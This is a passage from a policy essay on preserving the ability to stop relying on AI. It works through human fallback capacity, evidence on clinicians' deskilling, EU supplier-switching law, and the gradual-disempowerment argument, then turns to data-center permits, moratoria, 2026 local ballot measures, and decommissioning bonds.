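That is 5 × 700 ÷ 200, or 17.5 working days.

| Cases a day without AI | Waiting after a five-day outage | Working days to clear |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5,000 | 25 |
| 300 | 3,500 | 17.5 |
| 600 | 2,000 | 10 |

Spare capacity matters as much as fallback capacity. With capacity for 400 extra cases a day, the office would clear the 3,500 cases in less than nine days. Extra AI capacity may be cheaper than extra clerks, but every other customer of the same AI company will want it in the same week, so the office should reserve it by contract.

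Each person's delay is shorter than you might expect from these figures. If the office takes cases in order, nobody waits more than about three and a half working days. That may be acceptable for a parking permit, but not for a suspected stroke. Ranking cases by urgency would let the office handle all the urgent ones during the outage if there were only 200 a day, but not if there were 400.

A permanent withdrawal is much harder to handle than an outage. Suppose the office stops using AI and can add enough trained clerks each month to handle another 100 cases a day. It would take seven months before the office could keep up with new cases, and by then about 56,000 would be waiting. If it started with no fallback capacity, it would take ten months and the backlog would reach 110,000.

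### How the ability to do without AI disappears

An office can lose its ability to work without AI even if nobody decides to give it up. If a tenth of its experienced clerks leave each year and it doesn't replace them, fewer than half will remain after seven years, and those who stay may get out of practice. Managers also rebuild forms and procedures around AI tools. A manual that explained how to judge a claim may become instructions for a model, and clerks may no longer find the information they need in the case files.

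Essential services can also come to depend on AI through their software. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes how AI agents increasingly plan, write, test and revise software. People used to write most of the specifications, code and tests and keep them as a record. AI agents also produce plans and draft code that they soon overwrite, so the reasons for a design can be lost. Schieferdecker argues that this makes control over the tools and knowledge needed to produce software more strategically important.

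This analysis of where software engineering is going doesn't measure how many organizations could no longer maintain their systems by hand. Programmers can still read code that an AI system wrote, and a different company's model can usually take over the work. But an office might have far more code than its remaining programmers could maintain. If they can repair the claims system only with an AI coding tool, the office is like a power plant that needs grid electricity to start. The programmers could test whether they can still repair the system without AI by fixing a real fault that way once a year.

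### Whether doctors lost their skills

The best-known evidence that AI weakens professional skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after.

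The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. After AI was introduced, they found one in 22.4% of patients when working without it. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

AI may not have caused all of the drop, or any of it. The centers didn't randomly assign patients to the earlier and later periods. The doctors were also much busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the study after AI arrived, including those done with it, compared with 795 before. They may have hurried, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study didn't report how long they spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

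A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

| Doctors and what they found | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterward |
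|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | Not part of the main comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (larger polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (larger polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors seemed to keep part of their improvement, but most of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctors did the colonoscopies, since those who found more polyps did a larger share of the procedures in the last phase. The trial therefore found no lasting learning or harm. But it was small, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The results also don't rule out a modest decline among experienced doctors.

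*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skills only in the Polish study. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, treats another colonoscopy study as reassuring. Skill loss is therefore a plausible risk, but not an established one. The studies also covered only doctors who had already learned to work without AI. None tested people who train with AI from the first day, who might never learn to work without it.

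### When everyone stops checking

Checking an AI system's work helps people keep their skills, but competition can discourage it. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models this as a prisoner's dilemma, where each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Suppose two accounting firms can each check AI's work or accept it unchecked. The table's numbers are invented, but their order follows Hila's model.

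| | Profit if the rival checks | Profit if the rival doesn't |
|---|---:|---:|
| Firm checks | 3 | 1 |
| Firm doesn't check | 4 | 2 |

A firm earns more by not checking, whatever its rival does, because it can work faster and charge less. So both firms stop checking and earn 2 each, although they would earn 3 each if both checked. Errors spread, and fewer people are left who could find them.

Hila also adapts Arthur's model of how an early lead can decide which technology wins:

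**value of delegating = quality of the results ÷ effort + benefit from each other user × number of users**

In Arthur's version, popularity only makes a technology more attractive. In Hila's, quality falls once use passes a certain level, because errors build up and people become worse at judging the results. Suppose quality divided by effort falls from 10 to 4, while the benefit of working the same way as everyone else rises from 0 to 5. Delegating is now worth 9, down from 10. But a person who goes back to careful work alone loses the benefit of 5, so if that work is worth only 7, they will keep delegating. Hila calls this "delegation lock-in".

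Delegation lock-in is one of three outcomes that Hila considers plausible. In another, a minority of users keep checking because they care about accuracy or want to understand the work. In the third, institutions require checks and records of where information came from. Even delegation lock-in may be temporary, since it can break down when undetected errors multiply and customers can't tell good work from bad.

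The paper is theoretical and has no data on how people behave. Its main practical use is to show why advice to be careful may fail and what might work better. If each firm in the example faced a penalty of 2 for unchecked work, not checking would earn 2 or 0, and both firms would do better to check. Fallback capacity presents the same problem, because a bank that pays for trained staff it rarely needs has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. A rule covering both banks may therefore be necessary.

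### Leaving a supplier and leaving AI

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have a documented and tested exit plan for each outside technology service they rely on for a critical function. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house. The contract must also require the old supplier to keep providing the service during the transition.

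The EU Data Act covers customers of cloud services more generally, which probably includes many AI services sold online. Its switching rules took effect in September 2025. A supplier can require no more than two months' notice and then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days isn't technically feasible. Until January 12, 2027, suppliers can charge only their costs for switching, and after that they can't charge for it at all. A customer can still owe a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. Customers also can't demand the supplier's trade secrets, so a company that has adapted a supplier's model may get its data back but not the adapted model.

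Lawmakers may change the Data Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reduce the cost of complying with digital laws (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Commission's version would relax the switching rules for some customized services and smaller suppliers. National governments agreed on their position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the European Parliament expects to settle its position only in February 2027 (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The existing rules therefore still apply, and the ban on switching charges should start on time.

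These laws make it easier to replace one AI supplier with another, but they don't require anyone to be able to operate without AI. A bank could meet DORA's exit requirement by switching from one company's model to another's, or by running a downloaded model on its own computers. DORA also requires plans for keeping critical functions running during technology failures. A bank might include manual work in those plans, but it doesn't have to keep enough trained people to replace the AI service for months.

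The office with 1,000 cases a day could change suppliers in about three months under the Data Act's normal timetable, but going back to clerks would take seven months before they could even keep up with new cases. If the problem is that AI systems in general make unfair decisions, the right to change suppliers won't solve it. A regulator could therefore set a minimum fallback capacity for the most urgent services and require a yearly test.

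### Losing influence without a decision

The benefits office's problem could also arise across a whole society. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI system seizes power and nobody decides to give up control. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies depends less on taxing its citizens' wages.

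The losses can reinforce each other. People who lose their jobs have less money to influence politics, so they find it harder to win laws that protect the remaining jobs. Meanwhile, AI-generated media could change what people believe and want. Each step can be reasonable for the manager or minister who takes it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarizes the predicted result as an effectively irreversible drift in which institutions slowly stop serving human interests.

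Jedlička objects that this account includes feedback that worsens the problem but omits feedback that would slow it. People notice what is happening to them and organize. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organize. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the EU to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

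The objection gives good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and suggests that people whose incomes depend on AI could form a bloc to defend it. Both papers rely on argument and historical comparison, so neither can show how likely the outcome is.

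Fallback capacity would also make it more realistic for voters to demand that a government stop using AI in its courts or tax offices, because the government can't comply quickly without another way to do the work. Fallback capacity wouldn't give voters the political power to win that demand, though.

### What it costs to keep people in reserve

Countries that closed coal plants had other power plants to replace them, and a coal plant in Chile's reserve could sit idle for years and still restart. An office that gives up AI has to replace it with people, who take months to train and may lose their skills if they don't use them.

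Paying for a human reserve is hard to justify for short outages. Suppose the office keeps 30 clerks who can each handle 10 cases a day. At $60,000 each, they cost $1.8 million a year. If a five-day outage happens once every five years, the office spends $9 million to handle 1,500 cases on time, or $6,000 per case. Paying a second AI supplier to stand by would probably be much cheaper.

Practicing without AI can also harm the people a service is meant to help. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. If those figures held everywhere, doctors would miss adenomas in about eight more patients for every 100 colonoscopies they did without AI to preserve their skills. Zhou's own hospital found no such benefit, so the harm will vary. Doctors could avoid most of it by practicing on recorded examinations, or by examining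 a patient without AI first and then using AI as a check.

The reserve becomes much cheaper if the clerks have other useful work, such as handling appeals and difficult cases and doing random checks for mistakes by the model. If the office would employ them for that anyway, the extra cost is mainly practice time. If practice took a tenth of their hours, it would cost $180,000 a year, or $600 for each case handled on time in the outage. The clerks would also cut the backlog from a permanent withdrawal by 54,000 cases, which a second AI supplier couldn't do.

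A reserve is therefore easiest to justify where delay causes serious harm and replacements take a long time to train, as in emergency medicine. A city that uses AI to translate museum leaflets can reasonably go without one, since visitors can wait while the city hires a translator.

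## Permits, moratoria and duties to close and clear a site

A benefits office that keeps trained clerks can stop using AI, but the data center that served it can keep running for other customers. A government's ability to stop that site from growing, or to close it, depends largely on the permits it has issued and the promises it has made to the owner.

Most building and zoning approvals have no end date, so officials have no regular occasion to ask whether a site should remain as long as its owner follows the rules. They can create one by issuing permits that expire or by requiring a new review before each phase of construction. Legislators can also add a sunset clause, which ends a law or program on a set date unless they renew it.

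### Permits that expire

American dams show how an expiring permit can work. FERC, which also regulates dams, usually licenses private hydroelectric projects for 30 to 50 years and then decides whether to grant a new license. In 1997 it refused one for the Edwards Dam in Maine, which blocked migrating fish, and ordered the owner to remove the dam. The owner objected, and under a settlement a shipbuilder and the owners of upstream dams paid for the removal. Crews breached the dam in 1999. FERC could close a working dam without showing that its owner had broken any rule, but nobody had decided in advance who would pay.

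Refusals like this are rare. The Edwards license had expired in 1993, and temporary annual licenses kept the dam running while FERC decided. If a permit stays in force until officials act, the owner has a reason to draw out the review. The rule for what happens when officials do nothing therefore matters as much as the end date.

Data centers already need some permits that expire. Under the US Clean Air Act, a site needs an operating permit, lasting up to five years, if its generators or turbines could emit enough pollution. But regulators normally renew these permits if the equipment meets the pollution limits, and they cannot refuse just because a county no longer wants the data center.

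A short permit for the whole site would be hard to finance, because the buildings last much longer than the chips. Take the $40 billion campus described earlier, and assume that the permit always ends just as a set of chips wears out:

| Permit ends after | Unrecovered cost of buildings, equipment and grid works ($ billion) | Share of the original $40 billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 years | 9.25 | 23% |
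| 10 years | 6.5 | 16% |
| 15 years | 3.75 | 9% |
| 20 years | 1 | 3% |

An owner who knew from the start that the site would close after ten years would have to recover the full investment in that time, which would raise the yearly depreciation charge by about 11%, from $6.15 billion to $6.8 billion. A permit that officials would probably renew should cost the owner less than that. The renewal review should come about a year before the owner orders new chips.

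Developers can finance a project more easily when officials review each phase before construction, because those reviews don't affect finished buildings. The draft *Jefferson County Data Center Ordinance* in Iowa would require a permit before a developer clears land for any data center above 5 MW. The developer would need a new or amended permit for any major expansion that the first one did not cover. Officials would count all the planned phases together, so nobody could avoid review by splitting a 20 MW project into five 4 MW buildings. But if the first permit covers every phase, the county decides on the whole campus at the start. To be able to stop later phases, it would have to approve only the phase that the developer is ready to build.

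### France's reversible repository

French law requires Cigéo, the country's planned underground repository for highly radioactive waste, to be reversible. A 2006 law required any such repository to stay reversible for at least 100 years. In 2016 Parliament defined reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository in stages or to reconsider earlier choices. The law also requires waste packages to remain retrievable for a set period.

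Several procedures help enforce the principle. Andra, the state agency responsible for the project, must begin with a pilot phase, and the government must bring Parliament a bill on the lessons for reversibility before full operation begins. Officials must review the repository's reversibility at least every five years, and only a new law can authorize the final closure that would seal the waste in. Opponents argued that these measures still failed to protect future generations, but France's Constitutional Council rejected their challenge in 2023.

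Parliament could repeal the law, so it does not guarantee future generations a choice. But a later government would have to change the law openly to abandon reversibility, rather than let it lapse through inattention.

A government could copy the pilot phase and the five-year reviews for AI infrastructure, but it would have a harder job. A single state agency is responsible for Cigéo, and no competitor would take its customers if Parliament ordered a pause. Data centers belong to many private companies, which have spent their own money and could build somewhere else.

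### What weakens the power to stop

American developers can acquire vested rights, which protect a project from later rule changes, usually by obtaining a valid permit and spending substantially in reliance on it. Texas and Washington State protect many projects from the time the developer applies, so a long debate about a moratorium there can set off a rush of applications that the moratorium cannot stop. One solution is to pause first and write the rules afterward. Cox (2026), in *Supes Approve 45-Day Data Center Moratorium*, reports that supervisors in Mendocino County, California, adopted a 45-day pause in September and scheduled a hearing on whether to extend it for up to two years while the county develops permanent regulations.

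An owner whose data center is already running has stronger protection. When a town changes its zoning, it normally lets existing uses continue. Some states let the town set a closing deadline instead, if it gives the owner enough time to recover much of the investment. In 1954 a California court upheld a Los Angeles rule that gave a plumbing business five years to leave a residential area. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled out such deadlines in 1991. The same data center could therefore face an enforceable closing date in one state and have a right to stay indefinitely in another.

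A closure order can also lead to a claim for compensation, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. When a regulation reduces a property's value, courts usually weigh the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the nature of the government's action. Temporary pauses are fairly safe from such claims. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment. Ordering a new $40 billion campus to close permanently would be much riskier, unless its permit already had an end date. Owners might also object that a rule unfairly singles out data centers, but Columbia Law School expects that argument to fail because the sites place unusual demands on power and water.

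Some local governments sign contracts that give up their power to change the rules for a project. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local officials, compares ten agreements with data center developers. In DeKalb, Illinois, ordinances that the city passes after approving the project apply only if the developers choose to accept them. Frederick County, Maryland, agreed to freeze its zoning rules during construction in return for more than $110 million for schools, parks and other projects. If the county then restricts how the developer can use the site, it automatically breaches the agreement and may owe damages.

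The $110 million partly pays the county for giving up its option to act on what it learns. That may be a fair exchange if the county has thought about what it might learn, but it has to decide when it knows least about the site's effects. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that governments not grant tax breaks for longer than five years without a chance to renegotiate. The same rule would make sense for agreements that freeze regulations.

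Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 limits what the state and its local governments can do even without a contract. Any restriction they place on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts apply a similar test to many limits on free speech. The law counts preventing nuisances from data centers as a compelling interest, so a noise limit would probably survive. A cap on total computing capacity to keep the state from becoming too dependent on AI would be much harder to defend, because nobody could yet point to the harm it prevents.

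Local governments may also lack the authority to act. GovTech's *North Texas Counties Continue Weighing Data Center Proposals* (2026) reports that Texas counties have few ways to regulate or halt data centers. In June 2026, the federal Bureau of Land Management approved a data center on federal land inside Boulder City, Nevada. The city had to appeal to a federal board, which threw out the approval in October, according to Heath's *Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?* (2026).

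### The restrictions of 2026

Local restrictions on data centers became much more common in 2026. The Federation of American Scientists reviewed 42 local measures in 24 states and dated 33 to that year, six to 2025 and two to 2024. Fourteen of the 42 were moratoria, including a six-month pause in Minneapolis and one in Seattle that runs through June 2027. Another 23 were zoning ordinances, which commonly treat data centers as an industrial use and require a special permit, with a public hearing, before construction.

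The count is only a rough guide to growth, because the researchers did not try to find every measure and recent ones are easier to find. Their 33 also include a vote in Boulder City that had not yet taken place. But two of the measures went further than any earlier ones. In June, 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved the first ban on data centers by popular vote in the United States. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, issued the first statewide moratorium on data center permits.

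The November elections added many more. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 41 local ballot measures, and voters took the more restrictive side in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers:

| Measure approved in November 2026 | Number |
|---|---:|
| Full ban | 5 |
| Partial ban, such as one on large sites only | 12 |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 |
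| Zoning rules | 2 |
| Voter approval for certain projects | 2 |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 |
| Advisory vote against data centers | 2 |

Voters also defeated 13 measures that favored data centers, including the one in Boulder City, where nearly 71% voted against allowing the centers on city land. Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, were due to vote on three more measures in December.

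Nine of the 41 measures were only advisory, and some of the bans leave room for large investments. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that four Ohio cities banned data centers using more than 25 MW. Epoch AI estimates that data centers cost $44 billion per gigawatt, so a company could still build a site costing around $1 billion under these bans. Grove City, Ohio, set limits that are harder to get around, requiring voters to approve any development that would use more than 20 MW of power, 50 acres of land or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

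The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected stricter reviews of large developments by 325 to 105. The mayor disputed that this was simply a vote on data centers (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

Bans can be hard to reverse as well. GovTech's *These SoCal Residents Are Nation's First to Ban Data Centers* (2026) reports that only another ballot measure can overturn Monterey Park's ban. This protects the ban from a council under pressure from developers, but makes it harder to allow a quieter or cleaner design later. A ban with a sunset clause would have to win support again, perhaps every ten years. However, a moratorium that expires in six months may barely delay a project that takes two years to build.

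### Why a pause leaves working sites alone

A moratorium does not cancel existing permits or give officials a new reason to close a site that complies with its permit. Ohio and Illinois each had more than 200 operating data centers when their voters approved new measures, but none of those kinds of measure closes a working data center. Even Harwood's stricter reviews would not have affected the multibillion-dollar site that its council had already accommodated in 2025.

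Existing sites can also grow in ways that a moratorium on buildings doesn't cover. If an owner replaces its chips with ones that do four times as much work for the same electricity, the site's computing capacity quadruples without a new building or power line. A government worried about noise or electricity bills may not mind, but one worried about dependence on AI would have to limit computing capacity itself or make the permit cover equipment replacement.

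A pause is still useful if officials spend it preparing for later sites. One official who spoke to the Federation of American Scientists advised starting with energy, because it affects both the water supply and air pollution from backup generators. Officials could also use the time to write closure duties, which are much easier to impose before a developer has any rights.

### From a closure plan to a cleared site

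Duties to close and clear a site are common for wells, mines and solar farms but still unusual for data centers. Neuman (2026), in *Who will clean up when AI data centers become obsolete?*, reports growing concern about who will pay for cleanup if developers go bankrupt. In Virginia, the chair of Prince William County's board began work on a closure policy in June 2026 (Potomac Local News, *Prince William Chair Advances Data Center Decommissioning Framework*, 2026). The policy will come too late to be a permit condition for sites the county has already approved.

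The process should begin with a closure plan. One local official advised others to "approve a decommissioning plan when you approve a data center", according to the Federation of American Scientists. The plan lists the chips, batteries, generators, fuel and coolants on the site, who owns them, who will remove them and what condition the land should be in afterward. Ownership matters because a tenant may own the servers while a landlord owns the building. If the site has a gas plant, the plan should also specify whether it has to close.

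An engineer then estimates the cost. Suppose it would cost $70 million to remove the equipment, fuel and batteries and $50 million to demolish the buildings and restore the land. The county should ask for a guarantee of the full $120 million. The owner might argue for a guarantee of only $60 million because selling the used equipment would bring in the rest, but if the owner goes bankrupt, its lenders may have first claim on that equipment. The county should also update the estimate regularly, because if costs rise by 4% a year, the same work will cost about $178 million after ten years.

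The owner provides financial assurance, which is a bond, deposit or guarantee that pays for closing the site if the owner cannot. An insurer promises payment under a surety bond, a bank does so under a letter of credit, and an escrow account holds the owner's own cash. *Decommissioning Security for Data Centers and Other Commercial Development*, an analysis by the law firm Taft, explains that escrow is the easiest for a government to collect but requires the most cash from the owner upfront. Insurers may be reluctant to write bonds for obligations that are decades away, and their bonds often depend on a tightly defined trigger.

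The trigger is the event that obliges the owner to start clearing the site or make a payment. Existing examples differ in both the trigger and what follows:

| Place | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Susquehanna County, Pennsylvania | End of the data center's useful life | Removal within 12 months, with a bond to pay for it |
| St. Louis, Missouri | Site vacant for more than a year | A decommissioning plan |
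| Marysville, Ohio | Operations stop for more than a year | City can recover up to 100% of taxes for that year and the two before |

Susquehanna County has the strongest of these rules. Columbia Law School describes the duty as covering hazardous materials, cabling, electrical components and associated facilities. But the duty starts when the site's useful life ends, and the owner and the county could disagree about when that is. Owners of closed older data centers often kept a small crew of guards and mechanics on site while they looked for a buyer. An owner in Susquehanna County could do the same and say the site was only idle. A clearer trigger would be electricity use below 5% of the site's contracted capacity for 12 months, which anyone could check from the meter.

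The St. Louis rule has a different weakness, since an owner who has left a site empty for a year may have no money or staff to write a plan. Marysville's rule is more useful for recovering tax breaks than for clearing land. A lien on the property secures the city's claim, but the property may be worth little by then.

A site also needs to be cleared in the right order. Customers have to retrieve their data before workers erase and remove the servers, and batteries and fuel should be removed before demolition begins. St. Louis requires a certified recycler for electronic waste throughout the site's life. This is sensible because most chips will be removed long before the building is. An inspector can release the financial assurance in stages as the work is finished.

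A change of owner can also weaken a duty to clear a site. Most of the agreements the Federation of American Scientists compared allow at least some transfers without the local government's consent, and Marysville's agreement releases the old owner from liability once that owner gives notice. A financially strong company could use such terms to sell an aging data center to a weak one just before the cleanup is due.

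It is safer to keep a seller responsible for cleanup until the permits are transferred, as the sale of two Wyoming coal mines shows. Contura Energy sold the mines to Blackjewel in 2017, but the state had not yet transferred the permits when Blackjewel went bankrupt in 2019. Contura therefore still had a duty to clean up, and it agreed to pay a third company $90 million to take over the mines and that duty. A data center permit could likewise keep the old owner responsible until the new one has provided its own financial assurance.

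### When bonds fell short

Regulators have required oil and coal mining companies to post cleanup bonds for decades, but the bonds often cover much less than the cleanup costs. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2019 that bonds for oil and gas wells on federal land averaged $2,122 per well. Cleaning up a well typically cost between $20,000 and $145,000.

The main reason was that officials had not raised the minimums for more than half a century. A company could cover all its wells on one lease with a $10,000 bond, an amount set in 1960, or all its wells in a state with a $25,000 bond, an amount set in 1951. A federal rule raised these minimums to $150,000 and $500,000 in 2024. The cost of clearing a data center could rise faster than that of a well because the equipment changes often. Solar regulators have learned from this to some extent. According to Taft, some states require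 a new cost estimate for renewable energy projects every five years and others every two.

Several states let financially strong coal companies "self-bond", or promise to pay for cleanup without providing any security. Alpha Natural Resources had $411 million in self-bonds in Wyoming when it went bankrupt in 2015, and the state initially agreed to a priority claim worth only $61 million. Taxpayers avoided the loss only because a buyer still wanted Alpha's Wyoming mines and later replaced the self-bonds with proper bonds. A parent company's guarantee for a data center carries a similar risk. A guarantee from Google may be sound, but such guarantees are most likely to fail in the same downturn that closes the site.

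An insurer can have the same problem if it has guaranteed too many sites. In 2020 West Virginia's environmental regulator asked a court to appoint a receiver for ERP Environmental Fund, a company with more than 100 mining permits. The regulator warned that taking over all the company's sites at once could overwhelm the state's cleanup fund. A state should therefore be wary of relying on one insurer, or one shared fund, for all its data centers.

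Data center owners should probably provide most of the money for their closure guarantee before they install the first chips. Illinois lets the owner of a large solar farm provide its guarantee gradually, with 10% of the estimated cost due by the end of the first year of operation, 50% by the sixth and all of it by the 11th. That is reasonable for a solar farm, which should have a steady income for decades. But a young AI company might be at greatest risk of failing in its first five years. Under the same schedule, the county would hold only $12 million for a $120 million cleanup during that time.

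### Whether data centers need such bonds

Taft argues that governments should use closure bonds selectively. A mine or nuclear plant leaves contamination and has few other uses, while a data center has strong floors, good road access and utility connections. Another business might use the building for logistics or light industry once the servers are gone. A strict bond could also drive a developer to a neighboring county that doesn't require one.

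Columbia Law School is less optimistic about reuse. The largest data centers can cover millions of square feet, and their specialized design makes them harder to lease or sell. A town might find a new tenant for one such building, but probably not for ten that closed in the same slump. People in Appalachia have seen this happen with other industries. A campaigner writing for ReImagine Appalachia, who spent years seeking money to restore abandoned mines, fears that today's data centers will be derelict in a decade, but accepts that they might instead bring lasting jobs and tax revenue.

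Both views could be right about different parts of a site. Servers, batteries, fuel and worn-out cooling systems will have to be removed whatever happens to the building, so requiring a full bond for that work is reasonable. The owner could provide a separate guarantee for demolition, which the county would release if a new user took over the building. In the example above, $70 million would be secured regardless of reuse, and the other $50 million only until a new user took over.

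For a large campus, cost is a weak objection to requiring a bond. At an annual premium of 2%, a $120 million bond would cost $2.4 million a year, less than 0.03% of the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site in Epoch AI's model. Putting the full $120 million in escrow as cash would take 0.3% of a $40 billion investment. The burden could be much heavier for a small data center, because costs such as engineering studies do not shrink in proportion to the site.

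There is little evidence on how these duties will work in practice. Several people interviewed by the Federation of American Scientists knew of no data center that had shut down or been formally decommissioned. Older data centers have closed, as Columbia Law School notes, so their answers partly reflect who was interviewed and how new most large sites are. But local governments have had almost no chance to find out whether owners will follow their plans, whether insurers will pay promptly or whether cost estimates are roughly right. Until some large sites have closed, it would be safer to set bonds too high and return the surplus than to rely on precise estimates.

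### Reuse and public takeover

An old site's grid connection is often its most useful part. Columbia Law School points to former coal plants that now connect solar and wind farms to the grid or house large batteries. In Minnesota, the utility Xcel Energy built solar farms beside its Sherco coal plant to reuse the grid connection of a coal unit that closed in 2023. A closed data center could be reused the same way if its lines can carry power in both directions. The utility would have to check this, because engineers design a data center's connection to receive power rather than send it.

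Reusing a site can also replace one long commitment with another. The Homer City coal plant in Pennsylvania closed in 2023, and its owners now plan to build up to 4.5 GW of gas plants there, largely to power data centers. The project makes good use of the land and power lines, but it could keep the site burning fossil fuels for another 30 or 40 years. A closure plan can prevent this by limiting what may replace the plant, for example by allowing batteries and solar farms without a new review, but not gas plants.

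Alternatively, a government could take over an abandoned data center. Columbia Law School suggests that a state could run the computers for public purposes. A bankrupt owner's site might be cheap, and universities or hospitals could use the capacity. But the government would normally have to pay the market price for the site and then cover its electricity bills. It would also have to buy new chips every few years, so officials would soon have to decide, as the previous owner did, whether to keep paying for the site or abandon it.

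Public ownership would make it easier to close the site later, because the government would not have to compensate anyone else. Ontario's ownership of its coal plants helped in this way. But public ownership could also make closure less likely if public services came to rely on the computers. A state that takes over a data center to give itself time should set a closing or review date when it does so.

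### What a stop cannot undo

If one place restricts data centers, companies can build them in another. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019 and cautiously resumed in 2022. Meanwhile, developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state just across the water. Johor also offered cheaper land and power, so it would probably have attracted some of them anyway. The move may not have helped the climate, since Singapore gets nearly all its electricity from gas, while Malaysia gets much of its electricity from coal.

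Computing can move even faster when the machines are easy to transport. After China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, the global network lost about half its computing power, but it recovered by the end of that year as miners set up elsewhere. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share fell to zero in July and was back to around a fifth by September, apparently because miners had continued in secret. A gigawatt AI campus is much harder to move or hide, but its customers may be able to move their work within hours to another campus with spare capacity.

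A county's ban may only move a project 20 miles. This weakens a local ban as a way to limit AI, but not as a way to protect neighbors from noise or a river from overuse. If places across a continent acted together, their restrictions could make computing scarce and expensive for years.

Closing data centers also does not remove models that people have already copied. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable computers. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA models. Within about a week, someone posted them publicly, and Meta could not recall the copies. The largest model would fit on an ordinary external hard drive.

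In Bergen's terms, once weights like these have spread, remediation and reconstruction are no longer possible, and only containment and compensation remain. Closing data centers could still help with containment. Running a large model for millions of people takes a lot of computing power, so a country with few data centers would have much less AI in everyday use even if thousands of people kept copies. But closures would do little to stop someone who needs to run a model only a few times, which may be enough to cause serious harm.

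Published methods last even longer. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and any competent programmer can still follow their paper. If a government closed every data center within its borders, its engineers would still know how to rebuild. That makes a permanent stop harder to guarantee, but it also makes a mistaken stop easier to reverse, because the country would need to replace equipment rather than rediscover how AI works.
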